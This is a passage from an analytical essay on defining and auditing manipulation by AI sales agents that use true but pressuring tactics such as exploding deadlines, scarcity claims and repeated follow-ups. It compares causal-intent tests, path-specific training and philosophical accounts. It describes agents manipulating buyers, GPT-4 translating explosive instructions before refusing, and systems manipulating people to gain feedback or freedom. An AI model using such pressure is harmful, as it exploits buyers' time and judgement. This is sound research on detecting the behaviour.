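Under any of these definitions, every seller intends the purchase. If the buyer were certain to sign whatever the agent did, the agent would earn the same reward by staying silent, so the purchase was its reason for talking. Ashton's conditions also hold, because the agent could have kept quiet, can see the order arrive, expects its message to help and gains from the sale. The only exceptions are under Ward and colleagues' definition, where the agent does not intend the purchase if the buyer would have signed anyway, because it does not cause the decision. In all twelve test conversations, an agent intends the purchase if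 its message causes the buyer to sign.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path through the diagram as an instrumental control incentive. Intention also depends on why the agent chose its actual policy. If an agent could shorten the time a buyer has to compare options but doesn't, it has the incentive without the intention, so the test is worth applying to a narrower outcome than the purchase.

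### Aiming the test at comparison

The 20-minute limit seems wrong because it keeps the buyer from looking elsewhere. We can therefore ask whether the agent would still have a reason to impose it if the buyer could not compare offers anyway.

In the exploding offer, the agent earns an expected 1 with the deadline and 0.5 without it. If the buyer could not compare offers for some unrelated reason, an open offer would also earn 1, because she prefers the deal to nothing. The deadline would then add nothing, so the agent imposed it to prevent comparison. A supplier whose tariff ends this month because its own wholesale contract ends has a different reason for its deadline, since it would stop selling at that price even to buyers who could not compare. An agent that only tells the buyer about the supplier's deadline has not changed how much time she has, and under Ward and colleagues' definition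 an agent cannot intentionally cause something it does not believe it can affect.

The test therefore makes much the same distinction as the shoppers who distrusted invented deadlines more than Christmas ones. But a merchant could evade it by moving the 20-minute limit into its pricing rules, because the agent would then only be reporting an existing rule. To prevent this, an auditor has to treat the pricing rules and the agent as a single seller.

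The other pairs need different outcomes because the pressure works differently in each. The table shows whether the agent still has a reason to use its tactic when we hold one outcome fixed. An agent fails if it no longer has a reason.

| Pair | Outcome to hold fixed | Pressure version | Advocacy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | The buyer cannot compare offers | Fails | Passes, because the tariff ends for other reasons |
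| Final offer | The buyer cannot consult an adviser | Fails | Passes, because the price does not lapse |
| Persistence | The buyer is tired of refusing | Fails if the messages work by tiring her | Passes, because new information still helps |
| Repetition | The buyer's question stays unanswered | Fails if repeating serves to avoid the answer | Passes, because the agent answers |
| Scarcity | The buyer stops thinking it over | Fails | Probably fails too |
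| Social proof | Refusing feels odd | Fails | Passes, if the figure also works as evidence |

Deadline and Final offer come out best, because imposing the limit is a definite act whose purpose we can examine.

The results for Persistence and Repetition depend on why the tactic works. Eight identical messages may succeed because one arrives on the day the buyer's old contract runs out. The agent would then have reason to send them even to someone already worn down, so it passes the test, although the buyer receives the same eight messages either way. An agent may also repeat the main benefit because it has no information about the cancellation fee. The test correctly finds no intention to avoid the question, but the service is still poor because the buyer doesn't learn the fee.

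### News that informs and hurries

The main difficulty appears in cases of scarcity. If a buyer needs an installation this week, it is sensible for her to hurry when she learns that three slots are left. But if she were going to stop thinking it over anyway, an agent that cares only about the sale might gain nothing by mentioning the slots. By the test, the agent then counts as having mentioned them to hurry her, even though this is the advocacy version. Reporting a genuine deadline raises the same problem if we hold her hurry fixed instead of her time to compare.

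One reply is to hold the buyer's knowledge fixed and ask whether the agent would still mention the three slots if she already knew about them. An agent that wanted only to inform her would have no reason to, but one that wanted to hurry her might still mention them when she hesitated. This test would catch the broadband agent's "there are 11 minutes left", which told the customer little she couldn't have worked out from a clock. It would not catch an agent telling a buyer with no need of a slot about them for the first time. The news hurries her, so if she already knew it, she would already be hurrying and the agent would have nothing to gain by repeating it.

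Social proof raises a second problem, mixed motives. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a man, Louis, who plants a bomb that will kill two people. He wants both dead, and either death would be reason enough. If we hold one death fixed, he still plants the bomb to cause the other, so he intended neither under a test that takes the deaths one at a time. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner avoid this by holding several outcomes fixed together, provided the set contains nothing unnecessary. Ward and colleagues do the same.

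Suppose that citing the 71% renewal rate raises the chance of a sale by six percentage points because it is evidence of quality, and by two more because it makes refusing feel odd. If we hold only the discomfort fixed, citing the figure still adds six points, so the agent passes. The agent loses its reason to cite the figure only when we hold both effects fixed, so the full definition finds that it intended both. A human seller may offer the figure as evidence and regret any discomfort it causes, but an agent that maximises sales adds the two effects together and intends every effect of its message that makes a sale likelier. Under the full definition, the advocacy version of Social proof therefore fails if the figure makes refusing even slightly awkward and that awkwardness helps the sale.

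A tester could choose to count an outcome as intended only if it was a sufficient reason by itself, as the table does. This clears the honest advocate, but it also clears a company whose 20-minute limit both blocks comparison and shortens expensive chats. The company would keep the limit for the shorter chats alone, much as Louis would have planted the bomb for one death alone. Anyone writing a rule for auditors would have to choose between wrongly clearing the company and wrongly faulting the advocate, and the better choice may depend on the tactic. The full definition seems fairer for a limit that the seller itself creates, because the seller can save money on chats in other ways, while the sufficient-reason version seems fairer for a true and relevant fact.

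The results also depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with a version of the trolley problem in which someone diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where a man's body will stop it before it reaches five others. The person who diverts the trolley counts as intending the hit but not the death if the model has a separate variable for each, but as intending the death too if one variable covers both. Similarly, if a single node called "deadline" covers both what the buyer knows and how long she has, the modeller can't vary one while holding the other fixed.

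To find out why the agent set the limit, we have to compare its offer with the same discount without a limit. Comparing it with no discount would mix up the reasons for the limit with the reasons for the lower price.

### Testing an agent without knowing its goals

These calculations use the agent's reward and its model of the world, but auditors of a language model usually have neither. Ward and colleagues therefore give a behavioural version of their definition. The tester changes the situation so that an outcome is certain and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. If it does, that is evidence that the agent was trying to cause the outcome.

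They tried this on GPT-4, a language model OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and when the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting if the user's question already mentioned a banana but continued if the question mentioned an apple, so it had intended the user to say "banana" rather than name just any fruit. These demonstrations used only a handful of prompts, but they required no access to the model's internals.

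An auditor could run a seller agent through the broadband conversation many times, and in half of the runs have the customer say that no other company serves her street. If the agent stops setting 20-minute limits on its discount in those runs, it was probably setting them to prevent comparison. But the agent might also withdraw the discount, since a customer with no alternative needs no persuading, and the limit would then disappear with it. The auditor should therefore require the discount in every run and let the agent choose only how long it lasts.

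Even then, an agent that intended to prevent comparison might keep the limit, because the agent loses nothing by keeping a limit that has become pointless. Under the reward-based definition, it still intended to prevent comparison, because dropping the limit would be at least as good as keeping it, but its behaviour would not reveal this. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural and reward-based definitions agree, but only for an agent that behaves optimally in every altered situation and breaks ties in the way the proof needs. For a seller agent, this means assuming that it drops any limit that no longer gains it anything.

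The test also misses pressure applied out of habit. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put a coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin had not been its aim. Similarly, a seller agent trained on human sales transcripts might attach 20-minute limits to discounts only because the transcripts did. It would pass the test, yet it would prevent buyers from comparing offers just as much as an agent that planned to.

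The altered prompt can also change more than the tester meant it to. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. As Ward and colleagues suggest, the added words probably made the model recognise what the text was, or gave more weight to its training against harm. A naive reading of the test would instead conclude that the model had intended to teach him. Similarly, a customer who says that she has no other provider may sound vulnerable, and an agent may treat her more gently for that reason alone.

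Comparing customers who mention rivals with customers who don't would avoid some of these problems. The broadband agent offered its discount just after the customer said she wanted to look at two other companies. If an agent sets limits only after such remarks, habit is a less likely explanation. Its owner might answer that most customers never see a limit, so the agent has no general intention to prevent comparison. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* describes a similar defence from a carjacker, who argued that he didn't intend to kill because he would have killed only if the driver refused to hand over the keys. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence, although other courts have treated conditional intentions more leniently.

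### Foreseen side effects

The law has a second way to deal with people who claim they were aiming at something else, called oblique intent. A man who blows up his own plane for the insurance may truthfully say he did not want the passengers to die, but he knew they would. Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, proposes a formal version that requires no knowledge of the agent's utility function beyond what is needed to establish its direct aim. A side effect is obliquely intended if its probability exceeds some threshold, either given the action alone or given that the action also achieves the agent's aim. The second condition covers a bomb with only a 1.5% chance of exploding, because the passengers are sure to die if the bomber achieves his aim.

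Oblique intent would cover a company that sets a 20-minute limit to shorten its chats, knowing that hardly anyone can compare offers in that time. It would also cover some of the Persistence cases. In the earlier calculation, eight messages succeeded only about 34% of the time, well short of near certainty. But every buyer who gave in did so because she was tired or distracted, so the second clause applies.

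Counting oblique intent produces many false positives. Ashton notices that the bomber also obliquely intends not to go shopping that day, which is true but irrelevant. Every seller likewise knows that a buyer who signs with it will probably not sign with a competitor. An agent that truthfully tells buyers that an offer ends that day knows that many who sign will not have compared it with others. Using oblique intent therefore requires a separate list of the side effects that matter, and drawing up that list means answering much of the original question.

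### Path-specific objectives

A developer could train a seller agent so that it gains nothing from pressure, instead of judging its intentions afterwards. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) propose a method for this kind of training in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call a part of the world delicate if designers find it hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate influence on it could easily do harm. The agent trains only on the effects its actions have along approved paths in the causal diagram. Its reward is calculated using the values the delicate variables would have had if it had taken some harmless default action.

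In their simplest example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and gets a reward of 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as though the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long way round for a reward of 1.

For a seller agent, the approved path would run through the buyer's beliefs about the product. The delicate variables would be the time she has to compare offers and what she loses by refusing, and the default action could be an offer with no deadline and no follow-up. In the exploding offer, the agent would calculate a 0.5 chance of a sale with or without the deadline, because it would assume the buyer had time to look elsewhere either way. It would then have no reason to hurry her, though it would still have a reason to explain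 the product well.

The choice of path matters. Sahbane and colleagues used the method to prevent deception by cutting the whole path from one agent's action to the other's decision, which also rules out persuading and teaching. In a game where the first agent could earn reward only by influencing the second, it learned nothing. A seller agent would have the same problem. Sahbane and colleagues got better results from shielding, which starts from a policy known to be safe and rejects any new policy that a checking program finds deceptive. A developer could replace their check for deception with the narrowed test of intention. However, their program examines every possible situation, which is feasible in a toy game but not in open conversation.

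Removing an agent's incentive to cause an effect also does not remove the effect. Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific training in a simulation of content recommendation, with users' preferences as the delicate variable. Preferences drifted less than under ordinary training, and the recommendations remained about as accurate. But preferences drifted somewhat even when the system recommended at random, because simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Similarly, a seller agent with no incentive to tire its buyers may still tire them with long answers. It may also take advantage of pressure it did not create, such as when a buyer arrives in a rush, just as the path-specific agent in the ice-cream example takes the short path if the person falls into the river by accident.

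News of a deadline is a problem here too, because a buyer who learns that an offer is about to end both knows more about the offer (the approved path) and hurries (the forbidden path). Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem that experiments alone cannot establish the size of the approved effect when the agent's action affects a variable that affects the reward along both an approved and a forbidden path. A company could vary its messages across a million customers and still not know how many sales came from information rather than hurry.

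When the seller creates the deadline, a developer can cut the diagram earlier, so that the agent gets no credit for anything that follows from its choice of expiry time. Nobody then needs to divide the credit between information and hurry. Not letting the agent set expiry times would be a simpler way to achieve the same thing, as long as the merchant does not then impose 20-minute limits itself. Either change deals with Deadline and Final offer, but not with Scarcity or Social proof, where the agent reports a fact it did not create and the two paths divide only in the buyer's mind.

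Farquhar and colleagues note that further assumptions can make such effects measurable, particularly in simulations. But a simulated buyer would be only as useful as the programmer's guess about how much of her reaction comes from being hurried. A more practical approach might adapt a suggestion by Everitt and colleagues, which is to reward a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts, so that it gains nothing by changing users' opinions. A broadband company could train such a model on customers who had a week to decide, then reward its agent according to what the model predicts a similar customer would do. The training data would have to exclude anyone the company had hurried. This approach still would not help much with installation slots, because news that three are left this week would be out of date before a customer had taken a week to decide.

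## Definitions by hidden influence and bypassed reasoning

The causal tests concern what a seller agent gains and what it is trying to do. Many philosophers instead ask whether the buyer could see the influence or whether it bypassed her reasoning. This approach seems promising for analyzing truthful pressure, because an influence can be hidden or irrational without involving any false claims.

### What a hidden influence hides

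Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly influences someone's decision by targeting and exploiting a weakness in how she makes decisions. The influence is covert if she isn't consciously aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by trying to work out what was affecting her. Persuasion and coercion are open, because people who hear an argument or a threat usually know what the speaker is doing. People who are manipulated find out only afterwards, if at all, and then feel played.

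Planting a false belief is one way of hiding an influence, but Susser and colleagues include others, such as playing on emotions or cognitive biases. One of their examples, triggering people's tendency to conform by telling them what others have decided, is very close to the pressure version of Social proof.

Carroll and colleagues define covertness as the degree to which a person is unaware of how an AI system is trying to change her behaviour, beliefs or preferences. They leave open which facts she must be unaware of, a question Klenk (2024) also raises in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*. A seller agent could hide its attempt to influence her, the aim of that attempt, the psychological mechanism its message relies on, or how it chose that message. The results on the test pairs depend heavily on which of these we count.

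| What must be hidden | Pressure versions flagged | Advocacy versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The attempt to influence | None | None |
| The aim | Scarcity, Social proof and Repetition; perhaps Deadline and Final offer | None |
| The psychological mechanism | Scarcity, Social proof and Repetition | The same three |
| How the agent chose the message | All six, unless the company discloses it | All six, unless the company discloses it |

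The attempt to influence the buyer is open in all twelve conversations, because she knows she is dealing with a company's sales agent. She would notice eight follow-up messages, and a countdown only works if she sees it. A definition that requires a hidden attempt is more useful for an assistant that appears to give neutral advice while steering shoppers to sponsored products.

The agent's general aim of making a sale is plain, but it may have narrower aims that are not. A buyer who hears that 71% of similar households renewed can't tell whether the agent is offering evidence or trying to make refusal feel odd. She may not notice that it keeps restating the saving to avoid telling her the cancellation fee. The honest advocate has no such aim to hide, so the results look good, but they depend on our knowing what the agent is aiming at. An agent that maximises sales uses the 71% figure both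 as evidence and to make refusal feel odd.

Deadline and Final offer are doubtful for a different reason. The company doesn't say that its 20-minute limit is meant to stop buyers from comparing offers, but a buyer who wondered about the limit, as the shoppers with the one-day pizza discount did, would probably guess its purpose. Under Susser and colleagues' wording, an aim she could easily work out isn't hidden.

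Few buyers know that scarcity makes a product seem better, or that hearing a claim twice makes it seem truer. If not knowing the mechanism is enough to make influence manipulative, the advocacy versions of Scarcity, Social proof and Repetition count as manipulation too, because they rely partly on the same mechanisms. But Persistence doesn't count, because a buyer worn down by eight messages knows why she gave in. Susser and colleagues could reply that their full definition also requires exploiting a weakness, which the honest advocate doesn't do. That seems right, but then exploitation distinguishes the cases, and whether the influence is hidden matters very little.

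### Undisclosed optimisation

Buyers know least about how the agent chose its words. A shopper reading Javo's replies, for example, can't see which kinds of message its training favoured. If undisclosed optimisation counts as hiding, "three installation slots left" is manipulative even when the agent says it to someone who needs a slot this week. Klenk notes that a requirement of this kind would cover any influence from generative AI that nobody had declared as influence. The requirement can just as easily be too lenient. A company could write "we trained this agent to increase sales" at the top of the chat, and all six pressure versions would pass.

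Optimisation is more troubling when it targets individuals. Susser and colleagues worry that digital records reveal each person's fears and circumstances, which lets a company work out when and how to approach her. A seller agent might learn that tired customers respond to news of scarcity, infer tiredness from short replies late in the evening, and mention the installation slots then. The buyer reads a true sentence and can't easily find out why it came at that moment. Since the two versions of Scarcity use the same words, a hidden reason for the timing is one of the few things that could distinguish them. But a good shop assistant also chooses her moment without explaining why, so a hidden reason can't be sufficient.

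Covertness is also hard to measure. Carroll and colleagues point out that buyers may be mistaken about what a system was doing, and that asking whether it influenced them nudges them towards saying yes. One proxy is how well people understand the system, but even the designers of a large model don't fully understand its behaviour, so a company could not disclose everything about how its agent picks messages even if it wanted to.

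### The agent that says it is selling

Bělohrad (2019), in *The Nature and Moral Status of Manipulation*, argues that manipulation essentially involves deception about the manipulator's intentions. The victim may notice the influence but must be wrong about the intentions behind it. Cohen (2023), in *Are All Deceptions Manipulative or All Manipulations Deceptive?*, reconstructs the argument in two steps and attacks both. The first step is that manipulators always conceal their true intentions. The second is that this concealment gives the other person a false belief about the manipulator's state of mind, which amounts to deception.

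The broadband agent could open with "I'm a sales agent, and my job is to get you to sign today" and, having stated its intention, still use every tactic in the right-hand column. Bělohrad anticipates something like this. He grants that victims sometimes see through a manipulator, and says the real question is whether the manipulator could be truly explicit about her intentions. We can apply this to the agent by imagining it announcing the purpose of each tactic as it uses it.

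An agent would probably spoil the effect by saying "I'm telling you that 71% renewed so that you'll feel odd refusing", "I keep mentioning the saving so that you'll forget about the cancellation fee", or "you don't need a slot this week, but you were hesitating." The advocacy versions still work when the agent explains its reasons, because it loses nothing by telling a customer that it mentioned the slots because they need one. The test therefore gives the results we wanted for Scarcity, Social proof and Repetition.

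It gives the wrong answers for the other three. An agent that says "I set this limit so that you can't compare offers" leaves the buyer in the same position, since she still loses the discount if she looks elsewhere. The same is true of a price that lapses before she can reach an adviser. In Persistence, candour helps the seller. A clear-headed buyer gives in because she expects more messages, and "I'll keep writing until you buy" makes her more certain they will come.

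Only experiments could confirm that the other tactics stop working when they are disclosed. Cohen mentions placebos that, according to accumulating evidence, still work when doctors openly prescribe them as placebos. Advertising also works, although everyone knows what it is for. Perhaps a statistic meant to make you feel odd can still do so, at least partly, after you are told its purpose.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a weaker proposal by the political theorist Gregory Whitfield, which requires only that a manipulator's methods make its intentions deniable. This fits the 20-minute limit, which a company can always attribute to policy, but fits Persistence poorly, because a teenager who nags his parents for a phone has no need to deny what he wants.

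Cohen also argues that concealing information isn't necessarily deceptive, because keeping someone ignorant differs from causing her to be mistaken. A customer who doesn't tell a shopkeeper why she is buying something, for example, hasn't manipulated him. Withholding information can deceive when there is a clear expectation, promise or professional duty to provide it. By that standard, an agent may keep quiet about the reasons for its deadline if it is openly selling, but not if it presents itself as the buyer's adviser.

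### Manipulation in plain sight

Critics of the hidden-influence view have collected examples of open manipulation. Klenk borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies. Visitors may be fully aware of what he is doing and still be drawn in. In Klenk's other example, a subscription is tiresome to cancel, and subscribers notice the obstacles but keep paying. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, had earlier used Barnhill's story of Mike, who doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York. He tells her repeatedly over a weekend that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes. His tactic is obvious, but she feels guilty and cancels the trip.

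Susser and colleagues suspect that people in such cases usually try to hide their tactics and fail. On this view, the estate agent attempts to manipulate his visitors but succeeds only with those who don't realise. This is a fair reply to the cookies example, since a visitor can know about the trick without noticing how much the smell affects her. It doesn't work for the subscription example, because the obstacles wear people down when people run into them. Hiding the obstacles would achieve nothing, and the same is true of persistence.

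If open pressure isn't manipulation, it may be coercion. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a person who is aware of an influence is persuaded if she meaningfully assents to it and coerced if she doesn't. By these definitions, the agent coerced the buyer who signed to end the messages, because she was aware of the pressure but didn't meaningfully assent to it.

Cohen thinks "coercion" is much too strong a word for cases like this. We usually excuse people who act under coercion, and open influence is often too mild to excuse anyone. Drug companies, he says, often choose attractive sales representatives, whose attention leads doctors to prescribe their products. The doctors know what the representatives are for, and it would be absurd to say that anyone forced them to prescribe. Knowing about an influence also normally gives a person more control over how she responds, so if open pressure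 were coercive, the same pressure applied secretly should be even more so. The buyer with eight messages in her inbox is in a similar position to the doctors. She knows what is going on and could block the sender, but something is still wrong with how the seller is treating her.

Klenk's main objection to the hidden-influence view is that it makes manipulation depend on how alert the target is, or on luck. He imagines a car salesman who appeals to a buyer's pride by telling her to think what her colleagues will say when they see the car. On the hidden-influence view, he has manipulated her if she doesn't realise what he is doing but not if she does, although he says exactly the same thing in both cases.

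Klenk argues that defining manipulation as hidden influence moves part of the responsibility for preventing it from the seller to the victim. The definition also encourages governments to educate the public when they should be restraining sellers, since education is often politically easier. Under a rule based on this definition, a broadband company could publish a guide to countdown timers and then argue that no customer who had read it could be manipulated by them.

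Defining manipulation as *attempted* hidden influence would avoid this problem, as Klenk acknowledges. It would also suit an auditor, who has a transcript of what the agent wrote but no record of what the buyer noticed. But the auditor would again have to establish what the agent was trying to do, and a seller that applied pressure openly would still not count as manipulative.

### Bypassed reasoning

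Manipulation defined as bypassing reason doesn't have to be secret. On the strict reading, which requires that the person not deliberate at all, none of Irving's ten tactics or the test conversations count as manipulation. Even the customer with 11 minutes left is thinking, though perhaps mostly about the deadline. The encyclopedia mentions an account by Eric Cave that covers appeals to unconscious motives. This might include a buyer who doesn't realise she is afraid of standing out, but not one who signs to stop the messages, because she knows her motive.

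On the loose reading, an influence bypasses reason if it works through emotions or mental shortcuts. Klenk objects that testimony works this way too. People generally accept what a credible source tells them without consciously reasoning about it, and they could learn very little otherwise. They also rely on rules of thumb, such as choosing the option they recognise, which is sensible when better options tend to be better known.

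Both points apply to selling. In all twelve conversations the buyer takes the agent's word for things she can't easily check, such as the number of slots or the date a tariff ends, so a definition that covers testimony applies to all twelve. "Most households like mine renewed, so it's probably decent" is also a reasonable shortcut for someone who knows little about broadband.

The exploding offer is a problem for both readings. In the earlier calculation, accepting it was the buyer's best choice. The deadline didn't bypass her reasoning in any sense. The seller was relying on her to reason about it, since a buyer who forgot the deadline might have looked at the rival. The same is true of the buyer who buys to avoid having to refuse eight more times. The encyclopedia quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who says that manipulation perverts the way a person reaches decisions without interfering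 with her options. An exploding offer removes the option of coming back but doesn't change how she decides.

Massimo Renzo's account, also in the encyclopedia, fits high-pressure persuasion better. He holds that manipulation makes use of a person's reasoning: the manipulator intentionally interferes with the person's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those efforts fall short. An agent that answers a question about the cancellation fee by repeating the saving fits this description well.

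Whether the exploding offer fits depends on which reasons count, which accounts of this type have yet to settle, according to the encyclopedia. The buyer responded perfectly to the reasons she knew about, but judged by the facts she chose wrongly half the time, when the rival's deal was worth 100 and the deadline stopped her from finding out. If we judge by the facts, Renzo's account covers the pressure versions of Deadline and Final offer. It excludes the agent that reports a supplier's month-end tariff, because that agent isn't trying to keep anything from her. The account fits Persistence less well, since the buyer may know all the relevant facts and still prefer to pay to be left alone.

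### A deliberately broad definition

Since hiddenness and bypassing each miss part of what people call manipulation, one option is to combine several accounts. Kenton and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, do this for AI systems that act by producing language. They call a system's communication manipulative if a person registers it and responds in a way that benefits the system, for any of these reasons:

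- it bypassed her rational deliberation,
- she adopted a faulty mental state, or
- she was under pressure, facing a cost from the system for not doing what it said.

The definition doesn't require intent. Its benefit condition is meant to exclude random errors, but it excludes very little in selling because every purchase benefits the agent.

The clause about pressure deals with Persistence better than anything else so far. Refusing takes time and irritates the buyer, and the agent causes both. The clause applies only if this burden is what moved her to buy, so the advocacy version passes as long as she buys because of the new information.

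The clause also covers the pressure versions of Deadline and Final offer if losing an offer counts as a cost. But a customer who turns down an ordinary cheaper tariff also loses the £6 a month she would have saved, so without a baseline for measuring costs, the clause covers every attractive price. Whether the definition covers the pressure versions of Scarcity, Social proof and Repetition depends mainly on the clause about bypassed deliberation, which misses them if read strictly and also covers their advocacy versions if read loosely.

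Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too wide. Besides the graphic smoking pictures, it may cover stories that play on the emotions, jokes that rely on a momentary false belief, and plot twists. They defend the breadth on safety grounds, saying they would rather be aware of all such behaviour, even when it benefits the person. They don't claim that everything it covers is wrong.

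Klenk replies that a combined definition may have the false positives of each of its parts. He adds that a remedy for one kind of manipulation may do nothing about another. For example, a disclaimer might help against hidden influence but won't reduce the number of follow-up messages.

How broad a definition caution justifies seems to depend on what is at stake. Kenton and colleagues were especially concerned about systems that manipulate people into giving them better feedback or more freedom, such as access to the internet, where even one missed case could be very serious. In sales, a missed case usually leaves someone with a contract she would rather not have, and false alarms are more of a burden because there are so many conversations. Roughly 3,000 visitors a day wrote to Javo. If a broad definition flagged one conversation in ten, someone would have 300 to read every day. A company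 might accept that if it used the flags only to choose which conversations to examine more closely. If it blocked every flagged message, its agent might be unable to tell a customer about a real deadline she needed to know about.

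## Definitions by induced mistakes and by indifference to reasons

Kenton and colleagues' definition joins several conditions with "or", so it doesn't explain what bypassed reasoning, faulty beliefs and pressure have in common. Two philosophers have each proposed a single condition to cover all three. Robert Noggle, who writes the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation, holds that a manipulator tries to get someone to make a mistake. Klenk holds that a manipulator picks whatever influence works, without caring whether it shows the other person any reasons. An auditor applying Noggle's condition has to look at the buyer's thinking, while one applying Klenk's has to find out how the seller agent came to choose its words.

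### Trickery without falsehood

Noggle first treated manipulation as a kind of trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) compares the manipulator to someone who adjusts another person's three psychological levers: belief, desire and emotion. Each has its own ideals. For example, beliefs should be true, attention should go to whatever matters most for the choice, and emotions should suit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these ideals. Deception is the special case in which the result is a false belief.

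Defining manipulation by the mistakes it induces is useful for truthful pressure, because a true sentence can cause a misplaced worry or draw attention to the wrong thing. In *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill tests the account on pairs of similar cases. She compares the smell of cookies at a house viewing with the same smell from a bakery. The smell is manipulative only at the house, presumably because an appetite for cookies is a reason to buy cookies but not a house. She also compares the case in which Mike makes Janice feel guilty about her trip with one in which his daughter has embezzled money from her employer. Mike repeats himself in both cases but is manipulative only in the first, where his target has nothing to feel guilty about.

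The Scarcity pair has the same structure. News that three installation slots are left should worry a buyer who needs one this week, but not one who doesn't. The trickery account easily separates these two conversations, which was difficult with the causal test of intention. It also gives the expected results for two other pairs. The 71% renewal figure may reasonably make a buyer more confident about the contract, but it is no reason to feel odd about refusing. An agent that restates the saving when a buyer asks about the cancellation fee draws her attention away from something she needs to know.

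Philosophers disagree about whose ideals count. Noggle uses the ideals that the influencer thinks apply to the other person, just as a lie depends on what the liar believes. Others, including Sunstein, use objective standards. These would suit an auditor of seller agents better, because it is much easier to establish that a buyer didn't need a slot this week than to establish what the agent thought she should worry about.

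Barnhill considers the account nearly right but too broad, because an appeal to self-interest can make someone fall short of an ideal without manipulating her. Suppose a customer owes her present supplier some loyalty because it kept her connected when she couldn't pay, but she switches when an agent tells her she would save £10 a month. Perhaps she should have stayed, but the agent didn't manipulate her by telling her the saving. Barnhill therefore counts only failings that typically go against a person's own interest, or are likely to in the circumstances. The word "typically" allows for manipulation that does someone good. In one of her examples, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient to get him to take heart medicine he needs, and Barnhill still calls this manipulation. A seller agent could similarly manipulate a buyer into a contract that suits her.

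### Why pressure did not fit

Nagging and peer pressure don't seem to require any faulty belief or emotion. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes Mark, a terrible cook, who tells his wife he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat the lunch he made. He isn't trying to convince her that the food is good, and if he means it, she is right to be alarmed. In another of Klenk's examples, a student who hates drinking joins in because he thinks, perhaps correctly, that he will otherwise lose his cheap room in a fraternity house.

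Several philosophers have described manipulation, or some of it, as pressure that falls short of coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King on a patient who isn't convinced that he should take a drug but takes it because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver say that influence becomes manipulative when the influencer stops trying to convince someone in good faith and starts pressing on whatever seems exploitable in her motivation. That describes the pressure version of Persistence well, because the agent has nothing new to tell the buyer after she refuses, so any further message can't work by informing her.

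Most of these philosophers claim only that pressure is one form of manipulation, which leaves it unclear why nagging and trickery share the name. They also need to say which pressure counts, since a very good price puts some pressure on a buyer too. Joel Rudinow, whose 1978 paper the encyclopedia discusses, counts pressure as manipulative only if it is aimed at a supposed weakness that will leave the person unable to resist. This comes close to Noggle's later answer.

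### Manipulation as an attempt to cause a mistake

In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020), Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the person acts akratically, that is, against her own better judgement. He counts this as a mistake, like adopting a false belief or a misplaced fear, so he defines all manipulation as an attempt to get someone to make a mistake. He defended this view in a 2025 book and discusses its four main elements in *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (2026).

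We can apply the account to the test pairs by imagining a buyer who never makes mistakes. She believes only what the evidence supports, attends to what matters and always does what she judges best. A tactic depends on mistakes if it would win no extra sales from her.

| Pair | Mistake that the pressure version could exploit | Would the tactic work on a buyer who makes no mistakes? |
|---|---|---|
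| Deadline | None needed | Yes |
| Final offer | None needed | Yes |
| Scarcity | Worrying about a shortage that doesn't affect her | No |
| Social proof | Treating the oddness of refusing as a reason to sign | Only as far as the figure is good evidence |
| Repetition | Forgetting about the cancellation fee | No |
| Persistence | Signing against her better judgement | Only if refusing costs her more than signing |

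This imaginary buyer is no use for checking the advocacy version of Repetition. She would never forget the main benefit, so an agent that restated it once in a summary would gain nothing from her either. An auditor would therefore also need to ask whether the tactic helps an ordinary buyer avoid a mistake, as a summary does, or encourages one, as dodging her question does.

Whether persistence induces a mistake depends on the buyer. The buyer in the earlier calculation bought because refusing eight more messages would have been worse for her than buying. She judged buying the better option and acted on that judgement, so she made no mistake.

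Now suppose a purchase would leave another buyer 3 units worse off, while blocking the sender would take trouble worth 1 unit. She works out how to block the sender and concludes that she should. But when the next message arrives late in the evening, she signs to be done with it, even as she thinks she shouldn't. She ends up 2 units worse off than if she had blocked the sender. Having already refused so often may have contributed to her mistake. The encyclopedia mentions Michael Cholbi's suggestion that resisting temptation can wear people down until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

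The agent may have sent both buyers the same messages. On the mistake account, it manipulated only the woman who signed against her judgement, although the woman who bought to get some peace also has grounds for complaint. Noggle could say that the agent wronged the second woman in a different way, by making refusal burdensome, which the next section discusses.

It can be difficult to tell whether someone acted against her better judgement, even from what she says. On the usual definition, a person is weak-willed if she does one thing while judging that she ought to do another, and could. Heinzelmann (2020), in *Conflicting Judgments and Weakness of Will*, points out that this definition gives the wrong result in dilemmas. Someone who judges that she ought to do each of two things, and can't do both, counts as weak-willed whatever she does, although being torn is clearly something different.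 Buyers are often torn. A woman may think that she ought to take the discount, because money is short, and that she ought to compare prices first, because she promised her husband she would. If she types "I really shouldn't" and then signs, the transcript isn't enough to tell whether she was weak-willed or only torn.

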